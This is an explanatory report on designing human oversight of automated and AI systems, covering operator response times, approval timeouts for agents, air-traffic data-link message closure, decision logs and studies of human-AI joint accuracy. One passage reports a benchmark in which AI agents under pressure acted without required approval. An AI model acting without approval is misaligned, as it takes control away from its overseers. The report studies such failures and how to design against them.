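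The 30 minutes is a cautious design assumption, not a measurement of how long people take. It allows time to notice a fault, identify it, plan a response and carry it out. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which ONR quotes, gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions out in the plant. The Western European regulators' association counts the time from the event that starts the fault, while ONR counts from when the operator becomes aware of it, which gives the operator more time if the alarm is slow.

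When a design does rely on a person, ONR expects the plant's owner to compare the time available with the time required. The time available comes from engineering models of the fault, and the time required comes from analysing the task, running it in a simulator or watching people do it. American practice is similar. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes a 1984 standard that gave simple timing rules for choosing between operator action and automatic protection. The current standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out how to calculate and validate the times.

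Under the 30-minute rule, the chemical plant operator should never have received the request, because nine minutes is too short. The inlet should close automatically. But ONR accepts that simpler facilities with fewer possible faults may justify a shorter period, and one vessel with one rising level may qualify. Automatic action also fits the threshold calculation. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive, but failing to cool a reactor is far worse, so even a fairly low chance of a real fault justifies acting. Patriot's designers could not assume that acting unnecessarily was the lesser harm, because an unnecessary launch can kill the people the system is there to protect.

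### Drivers who do not respond

A car that steers itself under supervision cannot wait 30 minutes for the driver to respond, and switching itself off is not a safe default either. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for systems that help with steering and speed but leave the driver in charge, covers two cases in which the driver does not respond.

A car may need the driver's confirmation before a single manoeuvre, such as a lane change. If the driver doesn't answer, the car stays in its lane. If the system instead starts the manoeuvre itself, the car changes lane unless the driver brakes or steers against it. The driver remains responsible in both cases, but in the second has less time to object and must notice what the car is doing.

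A driver may also fail to respond because they have stopped paying attention. The system checks for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road, or both, and warns the driver if they are missing. If the driver still does not respond, it brings the car to a stop. This is safer than handing back control, which would leave nobody steering. According to the regulation, such monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but not mental ones. A driver who is looking at the road may not have thought about the lane change.

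Regulators have gone back and forth over manoeuvres that the system starts. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) lists an adopted "01 series" of amendments with provisions for them, and an adopted supplement that removes references to them to prevent misreading of the regulation. Approval numbers identify the version of the regulation under which a vehicle type was approved, so what the system may do when the driver doesn't respond may differ from one car to another. In 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft of a further series. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway's representative had reservations because wider permission for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring these systems too close to automated driving, where the driver need not supervise.

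### Advice that arrives too late

Sometimes the software's response comes late. Penda had already moved AI Consult's check earlier in the visit, when clinicians could still easily change their plans. Korom and colleagues describe the model reading the notes in the background while the clinician keeps working.

An earlier trigger doesn't help if the response is slow. AI Consult seemed fast enough in testing before the launch. Penda's staff discovered that it lagged only when they sat with clinicians in every clinic, because response times rose sharply when many clinics sent requests at once. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda also chose a fast model, judging speed more important than the better answers that slower "reasoning" models can give on difficult questions. However, some responses may still take much longer than the average, and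 a warning that takes a minute may reach a clinician who has already sent the patient away.

The first version of the software showed nothing when it found no problem, so clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming. Penda added the green check mark to show that the software had finished and they could go on. An operator watching a blank screen has the same difficulty as an assistant waiting for a keypress, and a short positive signal solves it for both.

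### Approval timeouts for AI agents

Companies that sell tools for building AI agents now let customers choose what happens when no reviewer responds, and their advice differs. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that an agent without a timeout may stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back to a safe option, which usually means blocking the action.

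HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, documentation for a platform that connects AI agents to factory equipment, describes three settings for when nobody answers an approval request in time. On "continue", the agent carries out the action as if a person had approved it. On "skip", it moves on without the action for now, and on "reject", it cancels the action. The default is to continue after five minutes. HiveMQ advises customers to choose "reject" for high-impact actions, but they have to set this themselves.

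HiveMQ's advice for unstaffed hours is harder to defend. Its first two suggestions, notifying someone on call or running the agent only when staff are present, keep a person involved. The third is a short timeout followed by "continue", limited to actions that can tolerate an unapproved run. At night, no response nearly always means that nobody has seen the request, so the action is no more likely to be right than the agent usually is. The timeout then delays the action without adding any review, and if the action is safe enough to run unapproved, the agent may as well run it without asking.

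"Reject" is not always the cautious choice either. In HiveMQ's example, an agent asks to make an emergency stop on a production line after a failed quality check. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the agent cancels the stop and production continues. That may be sensible if the fault is cosmetic, but not if the line is making faulty brakes. HiveMQ lists six factors for deciding how much approval an action needs, including whether it is reversible and how many systems it affects, but the list omits the harm that follows if the action does not happen (*H* in the calculation). A designer needs to know that harm to decide whether to stop the line or let it run.

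A request can add to the confusion by describing a pending change as already made. In another HiveMQ example, the agent asks, "I adjusted the threshold... Was this appropriate?", but it does not make the change until someone replies or the time runs out. A person who thinks the change has already happened has little reason to hurry and may not realise they can still prevent it.

An agent may also go ahead without permission whatever the settings are. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 12 language models in 1,072 invented work scenarios with simulated tools, while a simulated user pressed them to get on with the job. In a category called "Insufficient Oversight", another model judged close to 60% of the runs unsafe, compared with 47.1% across the whole test. The agents did better where the boundary was explicit, for instance when someone interrupted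 them. Two of Anthropic's Claude models behaved unsafely in fewer than 10% of all runs, while Llama-3.3-70B did so in more than 80%. Several of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the scenarios deliberately pressured the agents, so the figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

Telling the agents that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited made most of them safer, but did not eliminate the problem. Making the agent unable to approve its own actions is more reliable. In one design AWS describes, the workflow pauses and sends a token to a separate approval application, and only that application has the credentials to resume the workflow. An agent that treats silence as approval then still cannot run the action, unless it has another way to reach the same tool.

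## Closing messages and the record of who decided

A reviewer may still be reading a request for approval when the time limit passes and the AI agent goes ahead. Unless they are told, they may spend ten minutes on a decision that no longer matters.

A *closing message* prevents this. It should state that the exchange is over, what was decided, who decided it, the version of the recommendation, and what still has to be done. Suppose the operator in the chemical plant decides to close the inlet valve only halfway, and the assistant revises its recommendation to match. A complete closing message could read: "Recommendation 41, version 2: inlet valve to 50%. Approved by the night operator at 03:13. Valve sensor confirms 50%. Overflow now forecast for 03:24. Operator to decide next step by 03:20."

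Without a closing message, the operator and the assistant may each wait for the other to act, or both may act. For example, the operator may think the request has lapsed and open the drain by hand just as the assistant closes the inlet, so the vessel empties and a pump that draws from it runs dry. If the message does not identify which version the operator chose, the day shift may see "close inlet valve" on the screen hours later and close it fully, even though the operator chose something else.

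A false closing message can do more harm than a missing one, because people stop checking. An assistant that reports "valve closed" as soon as it sends the command will be wrong whenever the valve sticks. Similarly, if an alarm stops because the level gauge has lost power, the operator may think the level is back to normal.

### Messages between controllers and pilots

Air traffic control has detailed rules for ending an exchange. Over oceans and in other areas beyond the range of ordinary radio, controllers and pilots usually exchange short text messages through *controller-pilot data link communications* (CPDLC). Because CPDLC connects two people, it can serve only as a model for exchanges with AI, not as evidence of how people respond to software. A controller's clearance also carries an authority that a software recommendation lacks, although the pilot can refuse the clearance.

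In ICAO's *Global Operational Data Link Document (GOLD)* (2013), the predecessor of the *Global Operational Data Link (GOLD) Manual* (2017), a message is *open* while a required reply is outstanding and *closed* once that reply arrives. A message that needs no reply is closed from the start. The meanings below come from the FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)*, which sets out the rules for American controllers.

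| Pilot's reply | Meaning | Effect on the controller's message |
|---|---|---|
| WILCO ("will comply") | The pilot understands the instruction and will follow it | Closes it |
| UNABLE | The pilot cannot comply | Closes it |
| ROGER | The pilot has received the message | Closes it, but is not a valid reply to a clearance |
| STANDBY | The pilot will answer shortly | Leaves it open |

ROGER is not a valid reply to a clearance, so a pilot cannot acknowledge one without telling the controller whether they agree to it. ROGER is for information, such as a message to expect a climb at a certain time. ICAO warns crews not to act on such a message as if it were a clearance.

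Each pilot should read a clearance separately before the two discuss their reply. The Data Communications Implementation Team's *NAS Data Communications Guide* (2025) tells them to load any clearance that contains a new route into the flight computer and check the result before accepting. This lets them see what the computer will do with the clearance while they can still refuse it.

One reply covers the whole message, so a crew that cannot comply with part of it must answer UNABLE and carry out none of it. Controllers should therefore combine only instructions that depend on each other. For example, a climb may be safe only if the aircraft also flies at Mach 0.80 or faster. If the controller sent the two instructions separately, the crew could accept the climb, begin it and then refuse the speed.

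### Delivery receipts

The network also sends technical acknowledgements, which show only how far a message has travelled. On one of the two networks that ICAO describes, the controller's system can receive an acknowledgement that a message has reached the aircraft, but not that the crew can see it on a display. This acknowledgement may be lost, so its absence does not prove that the message failed to arrive. The other network adds a *logical acknowledgement*, which confirms that the message is available for display. Neither acknowledgement shows that a pilot has read the message or intends to comply.

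### A clearance that closes

In an example from ICAO, a crew asks to fly at flight level 350 (about 35,000 feet). The aircraft and the ground system each number their own messages, and a reply includes the number of the message it answers.

| Message | Its number | Replies to | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew requests level 350 | Aircraft 8 | | Request open |
| Controller: STANDBY | Ground 12 | Aircraft 8 | Request still open |
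| Controller: climb to level 350 and report when there | Ground 13 | Aircraft 8 | Request closed, clearance open |
| Crew: WILCO | Aircraft 9 | Ground 13 | Clearance closed, report still due |
| Crew: maintaining level 350 | Aircraft 10 | | Nothing outstanding |

After the WILCO, every message that needed a reply has one, so the exchange is technically closed, but it remains operationally open until the crew reports reaching the new level. That report carries no reference number, because the clearance it relates to is already closed. A screen that listed only open messages would show nothing outstanding while the aircraft was still climbing. The chemical plant has the same gap between the operator's approval and the sensor reading that shows the valve has moved.

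The controller has to ask for the report when issuing the clearance, or the crew may not send one. Similarly, a plant that needs confirmation of an action should include that requirement in the original request.

### A clearance that stays open

Suppose the controller sends a new route and the crew replies STANDBY because the airline's dispatcher has to assess it. The Data Communications Implementation Team reminds crews to follow every STANDBY with a final acceptance or refusal. If this crew forgets, the clearance stays open, and the controller cannot assume that the crew has accepted or refused it.

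ICAO tells controllers to keep protecting any airspace that the clearance reserves until the crew gives an operational answer. The controller can call the crew by voice or send them a reminder to check for open messages, but should not resend the clearance. Resending it would leave two open messages with the same instruction, and the crew might answer one and overlook the other.

Under the FAA rules, a controller withdrawing the clearance must first issue the replacement by voice and hear the pilot acknowledge it, and only then may cancel the open message. If the controller cancelled first, the message would be closed on the ground while the pilot might still be preparing to fly the old route.

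Changes to a clearance can create confusion about which version applies. A controller might clear an aircraft to climb to level 390 and then send a separate message to reach level 370 by a certain time. The crew could take 370 as the new final level, so ICAO tells controllers to resend the whole clearance with the restriction included.

One version of CPDLC, ATN B1, gives the crew 100 seconds to reply to a message, and another 100 after a STANDBY. When the time runs out, the reply options disappear, the controller receives an error message, and the systems at both ends close the exchange. The crew then has to call by voice to settle the matter. In the software, "closed" can therefore mean that the crew accepted the clearance, refused it or never answered. A closing message has to make clear which happened.

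### Old messages and age limits

The 100 seconds start when the message reaches the aircraft, so they do not protect a crew from a message that was already old when it arrived. The US business aviation association NBAA (2017) reported that the Iridium satellite system kept trying to deliver messages for up to 24 hours, and several clearances arrived hours late. At least one crew acknowledged a clearance and changed altitude, although the clearance was for a flight the same aircraft had made nearly 24 hours earlier. *New CPDLC procedure on the NAT* (Mumford, 2018) describes what was probably the same event, in which the aircraft climbed 1,000 feet.

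Code7700's *Latency timer* explains how a message sent during one flight can reach the crew on the next. The communications unit on an Alaska Airlines aircraft failed, and a message from air traffic control did not get through. Resetting the unit's power on the next flight fixed the fault, and the message arrived. The unit did not identify the message as old and presented it to the crew as a control instruction.

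A time stamp could warn the crew that a message was delayed, but accounts differ on whether crews can see one. NBAA says they can, while *Potential CPDLC message delivery latency*, a warning from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, says crews had no access to the transmission time. IFALPA suggested that crews query any level change they had not requested.

That precaution fails if an old clearance matches a new request. *FANS CPDLC* describes a crew that asked for level 360 and then saw a clearance to climb there, which the ground system had not issued. The aircraft's manufacturer could suggest only that the crew had mistaken a request for a clearance or acted on an old clearance in the message record from a previous flight.

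A *message latency monitor* automatically checks a message's age. In 2018, air traffic services over the North Atlantic agreed to send crews a message asking them to set the monitor to 300 seconds. ICAO's *NAT OPS Bulletin 2018 002* (2018) notes that some aircraft had a deficient monitor or none. Some aircraft with a monitor displayed a late message with a warning and left the decision to the pilot. According to Airways New Zealand's *Latency Monitor Reject Analysis* (2021), Airbus aircraft instead withhold the message from the crew and send a rejection to the controller. The Airbus method is safer because the crew cannot act on the old clearance and the controller learns that it did not take effect.

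Late messages were rare in New Zealand's oceanic airspace. ICAO (2020) reports that Airbus aircraft rejected 101 of 116,377 messages as late, or one in 1,152. The rejection rate was about 4% for messages sent by high-frequency radio and below 0.1% on each of two satellite networks. About a tenth of the rejections came from errors in the aircraft's time source, so an age limit can also block messages that arrive on time.

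A recommendation from an AI system also needs an expiry time. For example, if advice to close an inlet valve depends on readings taken at 03:10, it should show that time, and after a few minutes the software should stop accepting approval and recalculate.

### Closing signals in AI systems

The green check mark in AI Consult is a closing signal because it shows clinicians that no alert is coming. Korom and colleagues explain that it also confirms that the software is running correctly. Without it, an empty screen could mean that the notes were fine, that the check had not finished or that the software had failed.

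The check mark reflects only what the record contained when the check ran, so a green mark for the diagnosis does not cover a drug the clinician has not yet entered. The physicians' reviews also showed that a treatment marked green can be wrong.

Software also needs a way to end a search that has failed. Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture*, describe a system that helps engineers correct small errors in the shape of titanium rotor blades. One AI agent uses fixed calculation tools to work out adjustments to the cutting process. A second agent, the critic, checks four things:

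- The proposal answers the engineer's question.
- Every number comes from a recorded calculation.
- Every constraint taken from the technical literature has a source.
- The adjustment is physically plausible and within safe limits.

If a proposal fails, the critic can send it back for revision, but only a set number of times. After that, the system stops and gives the engineer a report containing the candidate recommendation, the checks it failed and the minimum extra information needed. The request for this information is addressed to "a human operator or engineer". A factory would need to name a particular person and set a deadline, or everyone might assume that somebody else was dealing with it.

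Hoang and colleagues tested how reliably the system used its tools, how much the critic and the technical knowledge base helped, and how well the proposed adjustments worked in a simulation. None of these tests shows whether engineers who receive an unresolved case make a good decision.

### "The final decision is yours"

An AI tool may end its advice with a statement such as "the final decision is yours". This identifies who has formal authority, but it does not record a decision or specify what the software will do next. The statement could come from an assistant that waits for approval or from one that acts unless the operator vetoes it. "The valve will not move unless you approve" is more useful, because the operator knows that waiting will leave the valve open.

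It is less clear whether such notices make people check more carefully. In the flight-task experiments by Skitka's group, reminders and instructions to check did not reliably reduce errors, but a statement about responsibility might work differently. People who off-loaded responsibility in those experiments tended to make more errors, which suggests that a stronger sense of responsibility might help. But this is only a correlation, and a notice may not create that sense.

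Penda's studies do not answer the question either. Korom and colleagues say that all final decisions remain with the clinician, but they did not test whether telling clinicians this has any effect. The evidence for treating such a notice as a safeguard is therefore weak.

A direct experiment would show the notice to a random half of the participants and include some wrong recommendations. Researchers would record whether participants checked the underlying readings before answering, and ask outside observers whom they blamed for the errors. If the notice made observers blame participants more but did not make participants check the readings more often, it would only have shifted the blame.

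### What a decision log must hold

A closing message records the result of an exchange, but an investigator also needs to know how the person reached that result. Penda's managers could look up AI Consult's input, its output and the final patient record for more than 8,000 checks a day. But when reviewers examined the infant's death, they had no reliable record of what happened between the model's output and the clinician's decision.

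In the chemical plant, a log that filled this gap might look like this:

| Time | Log entry | What it helps an investigator establish |
|---|---|---|
| 03:10:05 | Recommendation 41, version 1: close inlet. Sensor readings, forecast and software version attached | Whether the advice was sound, given the data at the time |
| 03:10:07 | Message displayed on screen 2, with a copy of the whole screen | Whether the operator could have seen it, and what else was competing for attention |
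| 03:10:20 | Tone silenced at the operator's desk | That somebody probably noticed the alarm |
| 03:12:10 | Night operator opens the pump pressure page | Whether the operator looked at other evidence |
| 03:13:30 | Night operator, on a personal login, chooses 50%. Reason: "pump pressure" | Who decided, what they chose and why |
| 03:13:32 | Version 2 issued and approved: inlet to 50%, overflow forecast for 03:24 | Which version the approval covered |
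| 03:14:05 | Valve sensor reads 50% | Whether the plant carried out the decision |
| 03:14:06 | Closing message displayed: operator to decide next step by 03:20 | What remained open, and who was responsible for it |

An investigator may need the attachments to the first entry to repeat the calculation. Hoang and colleagues require their system to list each calculation with its inputs and outputs, and to link every reported number to one of them. If an engineer approves a proposal against the critic's decision, the system records that too. A language model's explanation of its advice cannot replace these records, because it can sound convincing even if a number in it is wrong.

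The log cannot show what the operator was thinking. Opening the pressure page does not prove that they understood it, and a short reason may leave out most of what they considered. If the software requires a reason only for refusals, accepting a recommendation becomes easier than refusing it. Asking for a few words in both cases would avoid this, but would be practical only for important decisions.

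ICAO recommends that air traffic services keep data link records for at least 30 days, in a form that lets investigators replay the situation and identify the messages the ground unit sent or received. Thirty days may be too short in medicine, where a missed diagnosis can go unnoticed for months.

Old entries must also be impossible to mistake for current messages, a mistake the crew that climbed to level 360 may have made. If the day shift opens the plant's log and finds "close inlet valve", the entry should show its date and the decision that replaced it, and it should have no approve button.

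## When the human's last word makes decisions better or worse

A log like the one at the chemical plant shows each time the operator kept or changed the assistant's advice. If an engineer can later establish which advice was right, they can use the same entries to determine whether the operator's final authority improved the plant's decisions.

### The accuracy formula

The answer depends on three numbers. The system's accuracy, *a*, is the share of its recommendations that are right. The operator keeps a right recommendation with chance *r*, and corrects a wrong one, by choosing the right action instead, with chance *c*. The final decision is right if the operator keeps good advice or corrects bad advice, so:

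joint accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Without the operator, accuracy would simply be *a*. Review improves on that only if the operator corrects more errors than they introduce:

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, 95% of them right, and the operator corrects half of the 50 wrong ones. If the operator keeps 97% of the right ones, they fix 25 errors and introduce 28.5, so joint accuracy is 94.65%, slightly worse than the assistant alone. If they keep 99%, they introduce only 9.5 errors, and joint accuracy rises to 96.55%. The operator catches the same number of errors in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often they reject correct recommendations.

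As the system improves, the operator has fewer errors to correct and more good recommendations to wrongly reject. The table shows how many correct recommendations an operator can reject before review does more harm than good, assuming the operator corrects half the system's errors.

| System's accuracy | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors the operator corrects | Right recommendations the operator can afford to reject |
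|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 100 of 800 (12.5%) |
| 90% | 100 | 50 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 95% | 50 | 25 | 25 of 950 (2.6%) |
| 99% | 10 | 5 | 5 of 990 (0.5%) |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 of 999 (0.05%) |

An operator who keeps 99% of good advice therefore improves a system that is up to about 98% accurate, but makes a more accurate one worse. Joint accuracy cannot exceed *r*, even with a perfect system. A simulation in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* showed this limit. When experienced clinicians seldom deferred to the AI and were right 70% of the time or less on their own, no level of AI accuracy could bring the team's error rate below 10%.

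The operator's habits also change with the system. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Dell'Acqua, presents a formal model in which better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so a more accurate system can lead to worse joint decisions than a less accurate one. The 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command, show how low *c* can fall. In the extreme case, where the operator approves everything, *r* is 1 and *c* is 0, so review adds delay but no accuracy.

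### Counts from a road-traffic experiment

Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, question the custom of leaving the final decision to a person. They describe an experiment in which people had a few seconds to recognise objects in road traffic. In one version, an AI system marked the objects first, and the person confirmed or changed its answer. That produced 3,390 results.

| | Person kept the AI's answer | Person changed it |
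|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 2,213 | 496 |
| Final answer wrong | 295 | 386 |

If each answer was either right or wrong, all three numbers in the formula can be calculated from these counts. The AI was right in 2,599 cases (people kept 2,213 of those answers and changed 386 to wrong ones), so *a* is 77%. People kept 85% of the AI's right answers and corrected 63% of its wrong ones. They corrected 110 more answers than they made wrong, which raised accuracy to 80%. People working without the AI were correct about 78% of the time.

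Söffker and Shyshova nevertheless conclude that the AI does best alone, because they put its error rate at 11.3%. They derived that figure from the model's average precision, which measures how well it finds and locates objects in a set of images, so the figure isn't comparable with the share of wrong answers in the experiment. Letting the person make the final decision helped a little, according to the experiment's own counts.

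### When some errors do more harm

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a damaged pump may matter far more than an overflow. With *W* and *H* again standing for the harm from wrongly acting and from wrongly holding back, review reduces harm if:

(1 − *a*) × *c* × *W* > *a* × (1 − *r*) × *H*

The operator who keeps 97% of good advice lowers joint accuracy to 94.65%, but the effect on safety depends on how much harm each error causes. If a damaged pump counts as 90 units of harm and an overflow as 10, the operator's 25 corrections prevent 2,250 units and the 28.5 needless refusals cause 285, so the plant is much safer despite the lower accuracy. If the two harms are reversed, the corrections prevent 250 units and the refusals cause 2,565, so the plant would be safer without review.

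These calculations use averages, so they also assume that the operator catches serious errors as often as trivial ones. If an operator corrects 25 harmless errors but misses the one that wrecks the pump, *c* is still good even though the operator has prevented very little harm.

### Doctors who accept wrong advice

Researchers can measure how often people correct errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each scan, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

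The last column of the table applies the accuracy formula to a system that is right 70% of the time, as the simulated system was on those 40 scans.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

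Only the very experienced group would have been more accurate than the suggestions alone, by about one percentage point. Experience mostly helped radiologists reject bad suggestions. All three groups did not follow about a fifth of the good ones, so the less experienced readers were both too trusting and too sceptical. The exact figures may not apply in clinics, where a real product would make different and probably fewer errors.

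More recent trials use language models, whose fluent explanations might make errors more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether training protects doctors from such errors. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished, which about 70% did. Researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the advice for one randomly chosen group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite the training and the freedom to ignore the model.

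That trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it did not test whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests it is. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice reduced accuracy below the level people reached without help.

A warning about which advice to doubt may reduce the damage. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its advice in each case. The ratings were derived from three other language models. Physicians who saw this information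 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The combined score doesn't show whether they rejected more bad advice or accepted more good advice. Because the advice was wrong in half of the cases, they also had far more reason to stay alert than a doctor whose software errs once a week.

### Dispatchers who ignore right advice

People can also lose the benefit of a good system by ignoring it. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested software that analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second, the software estimated the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. If the estimate passed a threshold, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher could ignore the alert or follow it by immediately sending an ambulance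 and a vehicle with a doctor. For a random half of the suspected arrests, the software recorded the alert but did not show it.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the software's alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). They were also no faster with the alert. The software had flagged all of these arrests. If the dispatchers who saw the alerts had followed every one, they would have caught the 22 arrests they missed and recognised the others about 20 seconds sooner.

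The trial may have missed a modest benefit. The researchers made it large enough to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of cardiac arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible.

The dispatchers also had good reason to be sceptical, because 82% of the alerts they saw were false. Across both halves of the trial, following every alert would have led them to recognise 54 more arrests and send 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest. If missing an arrest does more than 28 times as much harm as a needless dispatch, dispatchers should follow every alert, even though most are false. It may well, since early chest compressions can save a life, but that also depends on how many ambulances the city can spare. A dispatcher in the middle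 of a call is badly placed to make that judgement, but the service could make it in advance.

Penda's clinicians had less reason to be sceptical of AI Consult's red alerts, but they too left much sound advice unused. In another trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning compared with conventional resources. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that the model did well on its own. The doctors did not get the full benefit of the model, though they may have asked it poor questions rather than rejected good answers.

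### Overrides by child-welfare workers, police and judges

Experiments with planted errors can make people unusually suspicious or careless. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study real errors. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide which calls to investigate, and since 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The tool applies the label "mandatory" to cases with the highest predicted risk that a child will be removed from home, and workers need a supervisor's approval to skip investigating them. For more than a year, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and displayed wrong scores.

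De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the screen marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The follow-up visits supported these choices. Social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

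The workers did use the tool. After it arrived, they investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers still heard the calls and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have only worked with a score may not do as well.

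"Wrong" here means different from the recalculated score, which can itself be wrong about a child. The workers still investigated more than half of the cases that the screen had wrongly marked as mandatory. The study therefore shows that people with their own source of information can partly resist a faulty score.

Spanish police seem to have resisted their system's recommendations less. VioGén uses a questionnaire to estimate the risk that a perpetrator of gender violence will attack the same victim again, and the result affects whether she receives protection. *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) puts the number of active cases at around 60,000 at any time. Officers can raise the score, which protects against underestimating the risk, the more dangerous error. But according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), they trusted the score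 in most cases despite warning signs. This account is much weaker evidence than the Allegheny study because it doesn't report how often the score was too low or how often officers raised it.

Frequent overriding is not a sign of good judgement. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did at least as well as the algorithm. A group average would hide these judges, but a court that identified them could give them more freedom than their colleagues.

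### Limiting the number of overrides

If people override an algorithm too freely, an organisation can limit overrides instead of banning them. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 553 workers who restock vending machines for a large Chinese retailer. The task was not safety-critical, since a bad decision led at worst to an empty shelf or unsold stock. An algorithm set the quantity of each product, and the researchers randomly assigned workers to always follow it, to override it freely, or to reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine.

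Unlimited overrides cut stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. The limit of two cut stock by 1.28% without hurting sales, because workers saved their overrides for products where they had better reason to disagree. Experienced workers gained most from the limit. In the formula, the limit raised *r* while keeping the most useful corrections.

A fixed limit on overrides would be dangerous in a chemical plant, where the third wrong recommendation of the night might cause an explosion. Operators would also, in effect, lose their authority once they reached the limit. It would be safer to leave overrides unlimited and ask operators to rank their objections when several recommendations arrive together. The vending trial did not test this approach, which would suit only decisions that can wait.

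### What the pooled experiments show

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations analysed, the person made the final decision. The results below use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of results. A positive number means the combination did better.

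| Combination compared with | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| People, where they were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI, where it was better than the people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually made better decisions with AI advice than without it, but when the AI was more accurate than they were, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On pictures of birds,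 they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was more accurate than either one separately. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and many used students or online workers. They also gave people little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical participant made 30 decisions in one session without finding out whether the AI had been right.

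With such feedback, combinations did slightly better than the better of the two (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), but neither result was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). These comparisons are between different studies, and no experiment in the set varied the feedback itself, but they give a reason to doubt that the losses are inevitable. Many real operators also get poor feedback. For example, operators who shut a valve as a precaution may never learn whether the vessel would have overflowed.

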